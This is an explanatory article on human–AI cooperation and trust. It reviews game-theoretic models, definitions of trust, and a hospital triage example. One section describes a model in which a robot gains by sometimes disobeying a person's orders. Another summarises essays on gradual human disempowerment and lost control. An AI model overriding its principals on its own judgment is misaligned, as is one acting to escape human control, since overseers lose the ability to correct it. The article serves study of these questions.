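# Human–AI cooperation and trust

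## What human–AI cooperation is and why researchers called for work on it

Human–AI cooperation is joint action between people and AI systems that leaves every party better off than if each had pursued only its own immediate gain. Examples include a human driver and a self-driving car merging into one lane, or a customer haggling with a company's chatbot. When the AI system acts for a person or company, as the chatbot does, the gain that counts is theirs. The subject draws on computer science, economics, psychology, linguistics, law and philosophy. It also involves trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects them to go well.

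*Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* (Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2020) was an early call for a research programme. The five researchers, from four American universities, wrote this white paper of a few pages for the Computing Community Consortium, which advises US policymakers on priorities in computing research. They asked for federal money to study how people and AI systems can come to behave cooperatively, and they meant "AI" in the broadest sense, not just deep learning.

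### The argument about ceded decisions

Bertino and colleagues predicted that people will become more and more willing to let machines decide things for them, and worried about what would follow. Suppose someone lets one system run her heating and another plan her driving, and both do well. She stops paying attention to what they do, and then finds it easy to add a third system to coordinate them. None of these choices is bad, but each handover lowers her attention, which makes the next one easier. After enough handovers, it's unclear which decisions she still makes.

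A user who stops checking what her AI systems do makes fewer decisions herself, and she also stops giving the systems feedback. People and societies change their minds about what is right, often in response to some injustice, and a machine can track such a change only if its users send it feedback. Without it, the systems would go on acting on her old preferences, and she might drift towards whatever they do. Bertino and colleagues wanted machines that work as partners, whose conduct people can still see and redirect.

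They raised this concern as a question and gave no data for it. Both links in the loop could fail. People might watch more closely as the stakes rise, and one serious mistake might make them fully attentive again.

Later writers have extended the loop to whole societies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a "cycle of escalating reliance" in which people lose control through small, sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds competition as a cause, which the white paper lacks. It argues that economies and states have kept serving human interests because they need human participation, and that they will stop needing it if machines do nearly every job better than people. A firm that would go under without its automated managers can't dismiss them as easily as an inattentive user can start paying attention again. *How Could AI Eliminate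 Humanity?* (2026) grants that reasonable handovers can add up to lost influence, but points out that people delegate all the time and keep ways to change the objectives, the rules and the people in authority. The loss is permanent only if no realistic way to reverse it remains. The number of decisions people hand over therefore seems to matter less than whether they can take them back, which none of these works measures.

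Bertino and colleagues wrote that cooperation between a person and an AI will often be asymmetric, with the person ultimately in control. But that control is a right to intervene, which is of little use to someone who isn't watching the AI or can't understand what they see.

### Shared goals, self-interest and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Cooperation covers two different situations. Early research on distributed AI studied groups of programs that shared a utility function, meaning they ranked outcomes with the same numerical scores. These programs had no conflicts to resolve, so they only had to divide up the work. Economists instead start from self-interested agents. Cooperation can still arise among them, as Bertino and colleagues note, but it needs explaining, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model for studying it.

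Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used the payoffs below in *Playing Against the Machine*. They took the payoffs from an earlier experiment between humans by Dvorak and Fehrler, and paid their own participants eight pence a point.

| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 30 each | person 0, machine 37 |
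| Person defects | person 37, machine 0 | 17 each |

Take the person's side. If the machine cooperates, defecting earns her 37 instead of 30. If the machine defects, defecting earns her 17 instead of 0. So defection pays better in a single round whatever the machine does, and no guess about the machine changes that. If she thinks it will cooperate with probability $p$, her expected gain from defecting is

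$$7p + 17(1-p) = 17 - 10p,$$

which never falls below 7. The same sums hold for the other player. Two players who both reason this way get 17 each, though both could have had 30, and that is what makes the game a *social dilemma*: each party gains by not cooperating, yet all lose if none cooperates.

Even a person who is certain that the machine will cooperate gains 7 points by defecting, so trust alone doesn't make cooperation worthwhile. The person needs another reason to cooperate, such as a sense of fairness, or further rounds where defecting now would lose the machine's later cooperation.

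*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, cites a review that counts more than 160 behavioural studies in this area, and reports that researchers disagree fundamentally about how to implement the machine's payoffs. This choice affects what an experiment can show. If the machine's points go to a real person, defecting on the machine hurts that person. If they go to nobody, defecting hurts no one, and a low rate of cooperation may show only that participants correctly worked out which choice earned them more.

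### Coordination and obedience

In *coordination*, the parties already want the same outcome and only have to match their actions, as when drivers choose which side of the road to drive on. Coordination can still fail. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its ideas with games including the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters earn 1 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after hare earns 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2. Both prefer to hunt the stag together, but hunting it is the better bet only for a hunter who thinks the other is more than about 55% likely to join in (1.2/2.2). Trust is enough here, and talking is often enough too, because if one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, both do best by hunting the stag.

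*Obedience* means following an order. A machine can obey and leave the person worse off, because people give bad orders, and Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when that matters. In their model a person and a robot share one reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. At each step she gives an order, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Her orders are noisy: good ones are likelier than bad ones, but she slips. The comparison is between a robot that always obeys and one that treats each order as evidence about what she wants, then takes the action that looks best on all the evidence so far. The second robot's edge is what they call the autonomy advantage,

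$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{person's order})\right],$$

the extra reward it can expect over simply doing as she said. They prove that for a robot with the best possible estimate of her wishes, $\Delta$ is never negative, and that blind obedience is optimal only if the person never errs. The price is obedience itself. In any round where the robot follows the order its advantage is zero, so it can gain only by sometimes disobeying.

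The proof assumes that the robot correctly represents what people can care about. If its designers leave out something the person values, the robot mistakes sensible orders for errors, obeys less than it should, and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. If they include irrelevant things, it tends to obey more. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now, while aiming in the long run for machines that can tell when to obey. For example, a self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. The model also assumes that the robot's reward is the person's reward, so it doesn't apply to a machine that works for somebody else.

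### The candy bar and the gym

Both robots in that model depend on some link between what a person says or does and what she wants. Bertino and colleagues give an example of how that link can fail. Someone eats a candy bar and thinks the same day that she should go to the gym tomorrow. Her choice of the candy bar is a *revealed preference*, one that shows in her behaviour, and her wish to go to the gym is a *latent preference*, one that she holds but may not act on. The two differ because of biases such as present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever is near in time. A machine that learned her wishes only from her behaviour, an approach similar to what AI researchers call inverse reinforcement learning, would arrange for her to have more candy bars.

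Present bias pushes a person's choices the same way every day, so a machine that models human errors only as random would mistake the bias for a preference. The model of Milli and colleagues doesn't capture this problem because it treats the errors in a person's orders as random, and random errors average out over enough orders.

More observation may not help even when the person has no such bias. Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* summarises an example by Jesse Clifton of the Center for Long-Term Risk, based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Over many rounds, a responder rejects every split that gives her less than $4. She may be building a reputation to get better offers later, or she may have committed in advance never to take an unfair deal. Both explanations fit the data, however many rounds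 are observed. But in a one-off game, she would accept $1 if she had been building a reputation, since there would be no later offers to improve, and refuse it if she had committed to rejecting unfair deals.

Bertino and colleagues suggest that the machine could instead ask people what they think they *should* choose. They reasonably leave this as an open question, since asking has its own problems. Dafoe and colleagues observe that people probably can't fully state their preferences on broad matters, may not be conscious of some of them, and have reason to misstate them where interests conflict. And if a machine overrides her choice of the candy bar in favor of the gym, it has begun to decide which of her wishes counts, which is hard to reconcile with keeping her in charge. The white paper also warns that the ability to predict people, which a helpful machine needs, is useful to anyone who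 wants to manipulate them.

### The Cooperative AI programme

In December 2020, a month after the white paper, Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published a much longer agenda called *Cooperative AI*. They thought AI research had focused too much on games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, go and two-player poker, from which nobody can learn to cooperate. Using keywords as a rough proxy, they found that around 10–15% of the citations on multi-agent topics in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, against 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. Pure conflict is also rare among possible games. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, the great majority contain some common interest.

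Dafoe and colleagues identify four capacities that cooperation requires. *Understanding* is the ability to predict the consequences of actions and what others will do, often from their beliefs and preferences. Sometimes understanding is enough to make cooperation possible. For example, two researchers who want to work together can end up on different problems only because one doesn't know which problem the other prefers. *Communication* helps when the parties must settle on one of several stable outcomes, as in the Stag Hunt. It gets harder as their interests diverge, because each side then has a reason to mislead.

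*Commitment* is the power to make promises and threats credible, and the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why understanding and talk can't replace it. Even if both players understand the game and can discuss it, each would still do better by defecting. But suppose a machine's designers can bind it to cooperate if and only if the person does. With the payoffs above, she then gets 30 for cooperating and 17 for defecting, so she cooperates. If the machine were bound to cooperate unconditionally, she would get 37 for defecting and still only 30 for cooperating, so she would defect. *Institutions*, finally, are the surrounding rules, from informal norms to courts, that change the payoffs or make such commitments possible. On eBay, for example, ratings give a seller a valuable reputation that she could lose by cheating.

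This agenda overlaps with the white paper less than their titles suggest. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a person and her own machine *vertical*. Her wishes have priority, and alignment research tries to make the machine's aims match them. If that research succeeds, she and the machine have a pure common interest, which is an edge case for a science of cooperation. Their programme focuses on *horizontal* relations among several people or organisations, each with its own interests and perhaps its own machine, whereas Bertino and colleagues wrote mostly about the person and the machine. This difference affects what a person needs to know to trust an assistant. She needs to know whether it is competent and understands her wishes correctly, and if it is someone else's, she also needs to know whom it serves.

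Dafoe, Kate Larson and four others repeated the case in a 2021 commentary in *Nature*. They held that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). Shah liked the commentary's goals but was less sure of the method it favoured, multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error while interacting with each other. He could imagine that tuning a large language model towards cooperation with human judgments would work better. Five years later, Anwar and Georgalos used a language model, GPT-5.2, as the machine partner in their experiment.

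Skill at cooperation doesn't benefit everyone. Firms can cooperate to fix prices, perhaps through pricing software that exchanges no messages, and people who can make credible promises can usually make credible threats too. Dafoe and colleagues still conjecture that broad gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm, partly because gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides make them. That reasoning is weaker between a person and a machine, because only the machine improves every year.

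### Three claims to test

Bertino and colleagues predict that people will cede more and more decisions to machines. Records of use can provide direct evidence about this prediction. They can also show whether people who hand over more decisions check less, which the whole argument about attention depends on.

They also hold that some trust in AI is intrinsic and some can only develop over time. They don't define either kind, and no one can test the claim until both are defined.

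Researchers who called for this work also hold that AI systems are already too complex for people to understand fully as passive observers. Taken literally, this claim is hard to refute, since nobody fully understands a colleague either. It is more useful to study whether people who question, test or steer a system learn to predict its behaviour better than people who only watch it.

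## What intrinsic trust and earned trust mean

Bertino and colleagues did not define intrinsic trust or earned trust. Earned trust is easier to understand because it comes from experience of how a system behaves. Intrinsic trust must then be trust that doesn't depend on a track record, but this description covers several different things.

The white paper's wording supports at least three of these readings. It uses "intrinsic" only one other time, to say that people may cooperate out of "an intrinsic willingness to be helpful", so intrinsic trust could be a willingness that a person already has. Bertino and colleagues also want users to be able to assess a system's behaviour from their understanding of it, which suggests confidence in how the system reasons. And they ask for mechanisms and perhaps new laws to make AI systems act responsibly, which suggests confidence in those constraints.

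Suppose a hospital installs an AI system in its emergency department that reads each arriving patient's symptoms and vital signs and recommends how urgently a doctor should see them. A triage nurse can follow or overrule the recommendation. On the first morning, she can't yet base her trust on experience with the system, as she could a year later.

### Three readings of "intrinsic"

On the first morning, before either knows anything about the machine, one nurse may be inclined to go along with it and her colleague may not. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a much-cited account of trust at work, calls this kind of disposition the propensity to trust, a stable trait that determines how far someone trusts another party before knowing anything about them. *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir's review of 127 experiments on people and automated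 systems, calls the equivalent for machines dispositional trust. It distinguishes this from situational trust, which varies with the circumstances, and from learned trust, which is the closest of its terms to earned trust.

That difference should fade over the year. In an earlier review with the same main title, *Trust in automation* (2004), the engineers Lee and See reported that disposition matters most when a situation is ambiguous and less as a relationship progresses. A trusting disposition also isn't the same as gullibility. In one study they cite, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as an explanation worth investigating, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine.

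The nurse might instead trust the system because she can see that it reasons well. It ranks a man as urgent because he has chest pain, low blood pressure and cold, damp skin, which are the signs she would have looked for. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) uses the term intrinsic trust only for this kind of trust. She must understand the system's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match her prior idea of good reasoning. A hospital visitor who has no idea how triage should work could follow a short decision tree perfectly and still gain no intrinsic trust from it. The prior can be modest, though. Someone who knows only that the number of commas in a patient's notes shouldn't matter can trust the system a little more on seeing that it ignores them. How often people can follow the reasoning of current systems is a separate, empirical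 question.

Or her confidence may come from how the manufacturer built the system and from the rules that bind it. Perhaps a regulator approved it, and the manufacturer must pay if it fails. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers this way, knowing nothing about the particular engineer but a good deal about the training and regulation behind the job. Jacovi and Miller would call this extrinsic trust, since one of their examples is a doctor who graduated from an institute known for examining its students rigorously. They also note that their terms are unrelated to an earlier pair from Gert Jan Hofstede, who wrote of "intrinsic or enforceable" trust. Going by those words alone, enforceable trust would be the opposite of intrinsic trust.

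Two researchers can disagree about whether people have intrinsic trust in a machine only because they use the term differently. Each meaning also calls for a different experiment. A study of disposition compares people who face the same system. A study of reasoning varies what the system shows people, and a study of rules varies what they know about its approval or about who is liable. A positive result in one study provides very little evidence about the others.

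### Trust as the belief that a contract will hold

AI researchers haven't put much effort into defining trust. In *Trust in AI*, Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) sorted 329 papers by theme and put 16 under theories and definitions of trust, compared with 53 under trust and explainability. Jacovi and Miller made one of the more careful attempts, starting from a simple definition in sociology: A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts vulnerability to what B does.

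Vulnerability requires risk, which means the person must think that an outcome she regards as bad for her is possible but not certain. If a senior doctor re-examined every patient within a minute, the nurse could follow the triage system without trusting it. Jacovi and Miller conclude that experiments which ask people whether they trust a model on some trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness. As an illustration, they sorted seven datasets that researchers use to study explanations of language-processing systems by how much effort the task takes a person and whether an error would hurt anyone. Only two or three were suitable for studying trust.

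On this account, the purpose of trust is anticipation. The nurse wants to know how the system's decisions will turn out without working through each case herself. If she trusts the system but fails to anticipate what it does, her trust hasn't served its purpose.

What exactly she anticipates needs spelling out, and Jacovi and Miller show why with a model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than a coin. It seems obvious that nobody should trust it to be correct. But suppose an explanation reveals that it is usually right about one group of people and usually wrong about another. Its accuracy hasn't changed, yet a user can now tell when to believe it. What she trusts is that she can tell the good cases from the bad ones. Borrowing from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, they call any such expected behaviour a *contract*, and define trust relative to it. A person $H$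 trusts a model $M$ to keep contract $C$ if

1. $H$ believes that $M$ is capable of keeping $C$, and
2. $H$ accepts vulnerability to $M$'s actions.

The model is *trustworthy* with respect to $C$ if it really is capable of keeping $C$.

The nurse may have separate contracts in mind for heart attacks, for treating men and women alike, and for patients' privacy. She can trust the system to keep one and distrust it on another. Jacovi and Miller quote Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and crash on long ones, and who became sceptical again after every upgrade. A single score for "trust in the word processor" would not have shown these differences.

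Someone who distrusts a system believes that it may break the contract, and so refuses to be vulnerable to it. A person can lack trust without holding this belief. On her first morning, for example, the nurse probably has no view on how well the system handles small children. If she learns that it handles them badly, her distrust is useful because she can use the system for adults and examine the children herself.

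The contractual account also avoids an objection that Mayer and colleagues raised against equating trust with predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and for that reason nobody will risk bringing him any. In the contractual account, trusting a party means expecting it to do what it is supposed to do, not just foreseeing what it will do. Somebody therefore has to specify what the party is supposed to do. The nurse may assume that the manufacturer tested the system on children when it never claimed to have done so, which is why Jacovi and Miller want developers to state their contracts openly.

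### Warranted and calibrated trust

Jacovi and Miller call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose the nurse trusts the triage system because its screen looks clean and professional. Good screens and good models often go together, since both cost money, but the screen doesn't make the model better. She would trust a worse model behind the same screen just as much, so her trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and Miller cite a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

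Under this definition, researchers can test how much trust is warranted by measuring people's trust in the system, changing how good the system is, and measuring their trust again. They could handicap the system or replace it with one that is always right. The more people's trust changes, the more of it was warranted. A hospital could run this test in a simulation with invented patients. Jacovi and Miller wrote that methods for assessing warranted trust were underdeveloped.

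Sociologists usually judge trust by its outcome, and consider it justified if the other party didn't betray it. Jacovi and Miller avoid this test because luck can affect the outcome. For example, a friend who intends to keep a promise, and normally could, may break it because of a cold. Jacovi and Miller think a causal definition suits AI better because its capabilities are well defined. That is a strong assumption about a system whose maker updates it every few months, since its capabilities may change while the nurse's trust is still based on the previous version.

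*Calibrated* trust is an older idea, about how strong trust is. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, as it did on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust, in their usage, falls short of the system's capabilities, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See also measure trust by its *resolution*, which is how finely it distinguishes between levels of capability, and its *specificity*, which is how closely it tracks particular functions or moments.

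Jacovi and Miller treat "calibrated" as another word for "warranted". Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, rightly distinguish the two. They found that the 65 papers they reviewed defined appropriate trust inconsistently. One paper defined it as the share of tasks on which participants followed correct predictions and rejected wrong ones, which measures only the accuracy of their decisions. Mehrotra and colleagues call trust appropriate when a person's belief about the system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness, and they point out that this can happen even when the trust is unwarranted. The two distinctions give four cases when applied to the nurse.

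| | Trust matches the system's reliability | Trust exceeds the system's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| **The system's reliability causes the trust** | She has followed its results and relies on it about as far as they justify | Her trust rises and falls with its results, but always stays too high |
| **Something else causes the trust** | The screen impressed her, and the system happens to be that good | The screen impressed her, and the system is mediocre |

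The lucky nurse in the lower left comes to no harm as long as the system stays the same. If an update makes it worse, she will rely on it as much as before, while the nurse above her will notice and rely on it less. The nurse in the upper right shows that warranted trust can also be badly calibrated. Her trust changes when the system does, so she would pass Jacovi and Miller's test, which is therefore closer to a measure of resolution than of calibration.

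### Why earned trust isn't simply extrinsic trust

Jacovi and Miller's other cause of warranted trust is the system's outward behaviour. A patient may trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses, even without understanding any of them. They call this *extrinsic* trust and say that it amounts to trust in the evaluation. The system must perform well on an evaluation that only a system capable of keeping the contract could pass. The evidence can come from an expert's opinion, results in actual use, or a test set, which is a collection of cases with known answers.

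Although extrinsic trust resembles earned trust, the nurse can have grounds for it on the first day, before she has seen the system handle anyone, if the manufacturer publishes test results on 50,000 past patients. Her trust can also be intrinsic in Jacovi and Miller's sense and still take time to acquire, since she may learn that the system's reasoning is sound from a year of reading its explanations. The white paper's distinction between intrinsic and earned trust therefore conflates what trust is based on with how long it takes to develop.

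Bertino and colleagues say that some trust can only come with time, and this claim has some merit. As Jacovi and Miller explain, a test set supports trust only under certain assumptions. The test cases must represent those the system will meet, conditions must not change after the test, and the score must measure what the contract promises. But the hospital's patients may be older than those in the test, a new virus may change what a cough means, or the manufacturer may have scored the system on agreement with experienced nurses when the goal is to prevent deaths in the waiting room. A year of local results can expose problems that no published test would show.

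Experience has gaps of its own, however. The right answer often never arrives: if the system ranks a woman as non-urgent and she gives up waiting and goes home, the nurse may not hear what became of her. Rare cases are worse. Take a dangerous condition that affects one arriving patient in 5,000, and a nurse who sees 5,000 patients in the year. The chance that she meets no such case at all is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{5000} \approx 0.37.$$

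A test set can include several hundred cases of the condition because its makers choose the cases. For that contract, the evidence available on the first day may well be better than anything she learns on the job. If the manufacturer replaced the model in the ninth month, most of her year's experience is with a system the hospital no longer uses. Formal models can be used to calculate how fast confidence should grow with each success, but only if all the successes come from the same system.

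### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The contractual account defines what trust is a belief about, and psychologists have asked what leads people to form that belief. Mayer and colleagues reduced earlier lists of up to ten factors to three. *Ability* is skill in the relevant domain. *Benevolence* is the belief that the other party wants to do good to the truster in particular, apart from any profit, as a mentor does. *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable, so someone who puts making money above everything else doesn't qualify unless the truster shares that principle. A serious lack of any one of these can undermine trust. For example, a kind mentor who doesn't know how the company works can damage a career.

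Mayer and colleagues devised their factors for parties who act of their own will, so the factors need adapting for machines. Lee and See match them to performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). Performance fits fairly easily into Jacovi and Miller's scheme as a basis for extrinsic trust, and process as a basis for intrinsic trust. Purpose is harder to place. A triage system has no affection for the nurse or her patients, so benevolence has to refer to the intentions of the people behind it, and trust then depends partly on whom the system serves. For example, the hospital may have bought it to find the sickest patients sooner or to cut staff.

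People can judge some of these factors sooner than others. Mayer and colleagues proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, since people can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as they gain direct experience of the other party. On her first day, the nurse can ask colleagues at another hospital whether the manufacturer admits its mistakes, but it may take her most of a year to find out whether managers use the system's records to discipline nurses who overrule it. According to Lee and See, trust based on understanding the other party's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. A nurse who thinks well of the system's purpose may therefore forgive an error that would end the trust of a colleague who considers only its reliability, which helps the system's adoption but not necessarily the patients.

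For machines, too, people seem to care about more than performance. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review by psychologists at Kent and Oxford, distinguishes performance trust from moral trust, which concerns whether a system seems ethical and sincere. It describes a preprint on 20 kinds of AI system in which both were associated with overall trust, to degrees that varied by system. Performance was the stronger indicator for Google Maps, and morality for autonomous killer drones. A triage system is plausibly between the two, since it has to be accurate and also decides who waits.

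### Trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour

All of these factors affect trust through the nurse's perception of the system. Everett and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a system is trustworthy, whether people perceive it as trustworthy, whether they hold an attitude of trust, and whether they act on it. In the standard model, each leads to the next. Engineers control only the first. They can build a reliable system, but people form impressions from whatever cues they notice. Evidence is mixed on whether making AI more interpretable raises trust.

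People's trust in a system also doesn't always match how they act. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because the risk frightens them. In a cross-cultural preprint, by contrast, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgments by similar amounts on the advice of either. Lee and See give the example of an operator who trusts the automation but has no time to switch it on. They call the attitude trust and the behaviour *reliance*, and say that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it.

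A hospital could therefore misread its records if it treated compliance as a measure of trust. On the first day, the nurse may follow every recommendation because her manager told her to, without trusting any of them. After a year, she may trust the system a good deal but still overrule it often because she has learned where it goes wrong. Her compliance log would show her reliance falling, even though her trust had risen.

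### Whether people can trust a machine at all

Some philosophers think much of this discussion misuses the word "trust". In 1986 Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in the sense of depending on a mere thing. Someone who sits on a stool relies on it to hold her weight. If it collapses, she may be hurt and angry, but she has no reason to feel betrayed, because she never thought the stool had intentions. Mark Ryan is among those who apply the distinction to AI. As Everett and colleagues summarise the argument, genuine trust requires the trusted party to act from good will or respond to commitments. On this view, AI systems have no such motives, so people can rely on them but cannot trust them, and talk of trust may be dangerous as well as mistaken.

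Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò defend a less demanding notion of trust, which need not resemble trust between people or require a machine to have qualities only people have. In their view, trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring or control. The nurse who follows the triage system but re-examines every patient relies on it, and she begins to trust it when she stops re-examining them.

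Jacovi and Miller try to find a middle ground between these positions. They count automation as AI only if the user attributes intentions to it, and argue that "reliance" is the wrong word because people do treat AI systems as if they had minds. Oddly, this means that a nurse who talks about what the system "thinks" would trust it, while a colleague who treats it like a thermometer would merely rely on it, even if the two people behave identically. Everett and colleagues mention a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". A follower of Baier can accept this finding and reply that people are confused, because someone can feel betrayed by a machine without it having betrayed them.

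For most experiments, the dispute changes only the label. The number of times people check a machine's work is the same whether researchers call it trust or reliance. The dispute matters more when something goes wrong. Suppose that after a year the system ranks a heart attack as minor and the patient dies waiting. If only people can betray trust, the nurse's complaint is against the manufacturer, the regulator or the managers who bought the system. Everett and colleagues report a worry that calling AI "trustworthy" moves responsibility from such people to the machine. The everyday word makes that shift easy, though the thinner notion of trust doesn't require it, since the nurse can stop checking a machine's work and still hold its maker responsible.

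In their white paper, Bertino and colleagues feared that people would stop paying attention to machines that do well. If Ferrario, Loi and Viganò's thinner notion of trust is right, trusting a machine means no longer paying that attention, and the nurse who stops re-examining patients after the system has had a good year has done nothing strange. But she has also cut off most of the evidence that could change her mind. If the system gets worse in a way she can't easily notice, her trust will stay the same, and by Jacovi and Miller's test it will no longer be warranted, however good her reasons were when she stopped checking. Re-examining one patient in twenty, or having the hospital audit the results and tell her, would partly restore the link between her trust and the system's performance, with much less effort than re-examining everyone.

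## Models of how trust and cooperation arise

How much a nurse can safely reduce checks on an AI system depends on the stakes, the system's record and whether it behaves the same when nobody is checking. To make these dependencies exact in a formal model, a modeller specifies each party's goals, information and possible actions, then derives what each would choose. The result shows the conditions under which cooperation is possible, but only experiments and records of use can show whether real people and machines meet them.

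### When future rounds make cooperation pay

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Further rounds can change that. Suppose a person plays a machine with the payoffs that Anwar and Georgalos used, and after every round there is a probability $\delta$ that they play another, so neither knows which round will be the last. If they did know, both would defect in that round. Neither would then have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round.

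Let the machine follow *grim trigger*: it cooperates until the person defects once, and then defects for good. No strategy punishes defection more harshly, so if this threat can't keep her cooperating, nothing in the game can. A person who always cooperates earns 30 a round. If she defects at once, she earns 37 and then 17 in every later round. Cooperation pays if

$$\frac{30}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 37 + \frac{17\,\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

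Multiplying by $1-\delta$ gives $30 \ge 37 - 20\delta$, or

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{37-30}{37-17} = 0.35.$$

At 0.35 the two expect to play only about one and a half rounds in all, so they don't need a long future together. The same calculation applies to the machine if it, or whoever it acts for, cares about its points.

This condition makes mutual cooperation an *equilibrium*, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, no matter how likely another round is. The 0.35 figure also depends on her being certain that the machine will cooperate as long as she does, and she can't be certain of that with an unknown partner.

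Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments between people, therefore also apply a stricter test. They call cooperation *risk dominant* if grim trigger does at least as well as constant defection against a partner who is equally likely to be playing either. With the same payoffs, that requires

$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{30}{1-\delta} + \tfrac12\cdot\frac{17\,\delta}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\left(37+\frac{17\,\delta}{1-\delta}\right) + \tfrac12\cdot\frac{17}{1-\delta},$$

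which simplifies to $\delta \ge 24/37$, or about 0.65. The second term on the left is what she gets if she cooperates with a constant defector: nothing in the first round and 17 in each round after it. Her payoff from being exploited now matters, which it didn't before. If being exploited cost her 20 points instead of leaving her with 0, the first threshold would stay at 0.35 and the second would rise to 0.77.

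Anwar and Georgalos set $\delta$ at 0.8, well above both thresholds. At that value, the expected payoff from grim trigger over a whole game is 150 against another grim trigger player and 68 against a constant defector, while constant defection yields 105 and 85 against the same opponents. A player needs to think there's only about a 27% chance that her partner is playing grim trigger for it to have the higher expected payoff.

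Communication can make a player more confident that her partner will cooperate. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, models it as anything that raises this confidence without making her certain. By his formula, a rise from 50% to 90% would lower the $\delta$ required for cooperation from 0.65 to 0.41. Because some doubt remains, the payoff from being exploited should still matter. In his experiments, human pairs cooperated more when that payoff was higher, whether or not they could talk.

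Neither threshold guarantees cooperation, and both predict where it will fail better than where it will succeed. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants who played against other people, and looked at how participants opened their seventh repeated game, when they had some experience. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, 49% cooperated, compared with 14% where it could not. Where cooperation met the stricter condition of being risk dominant, 56% cooperated, compared with 16% where it did not.

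They also leave out the effort of finding out what the other player did, which matters a great deal with machines. Grim trigger requires each player to know this. A customer whose shopping chatbot recommends a kettle doesn't know whether it picked the best kettle for her or the one with the highest profit margin, and finding out could take an evening.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models a game in which checking whether a partner cooperated lowers a player's payoff. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, requires this check every round. Han and colleagues define trust as a way to avoid most of this loss, which is close to the thin notion of trust as reliance with little monitoring.

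The model's trusting player starts with tit-for-tat and checks her partner's move every round. She keeps a score of her partner's cooperative moves minus the defections. Once the score reaches a threshold, set at three, she cooperates every round and checks only with probability $p$, normally one in four. If a check reveals a defection, she returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. The model also includes an exploiter, who cooperates until the score reaches the same threshold and defects from then on.

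Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory to see which strategies would spread. In their model, 100 players meet in pairs for an average of 50 rounds. Players tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally one switches strategy at random. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, and a player who checks normally loses 0.25 points per check. The trusting strategy competes with tit-for-tat, constant cooperation, constant defection and the exploiter, and its success is the share of time in which everyone uses it.

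The trusting strategy was the most common when a check cost between 0 and 0.3 points. Tit-for-tat was about as common when checks were free but became rare as their cost rose, and constant defection was the most common when they cost a lot. Adding the trusting and exploiting strategies to the other three usually raised overall cooperation, even when checks were so expensive that few players used the trusting strategy.

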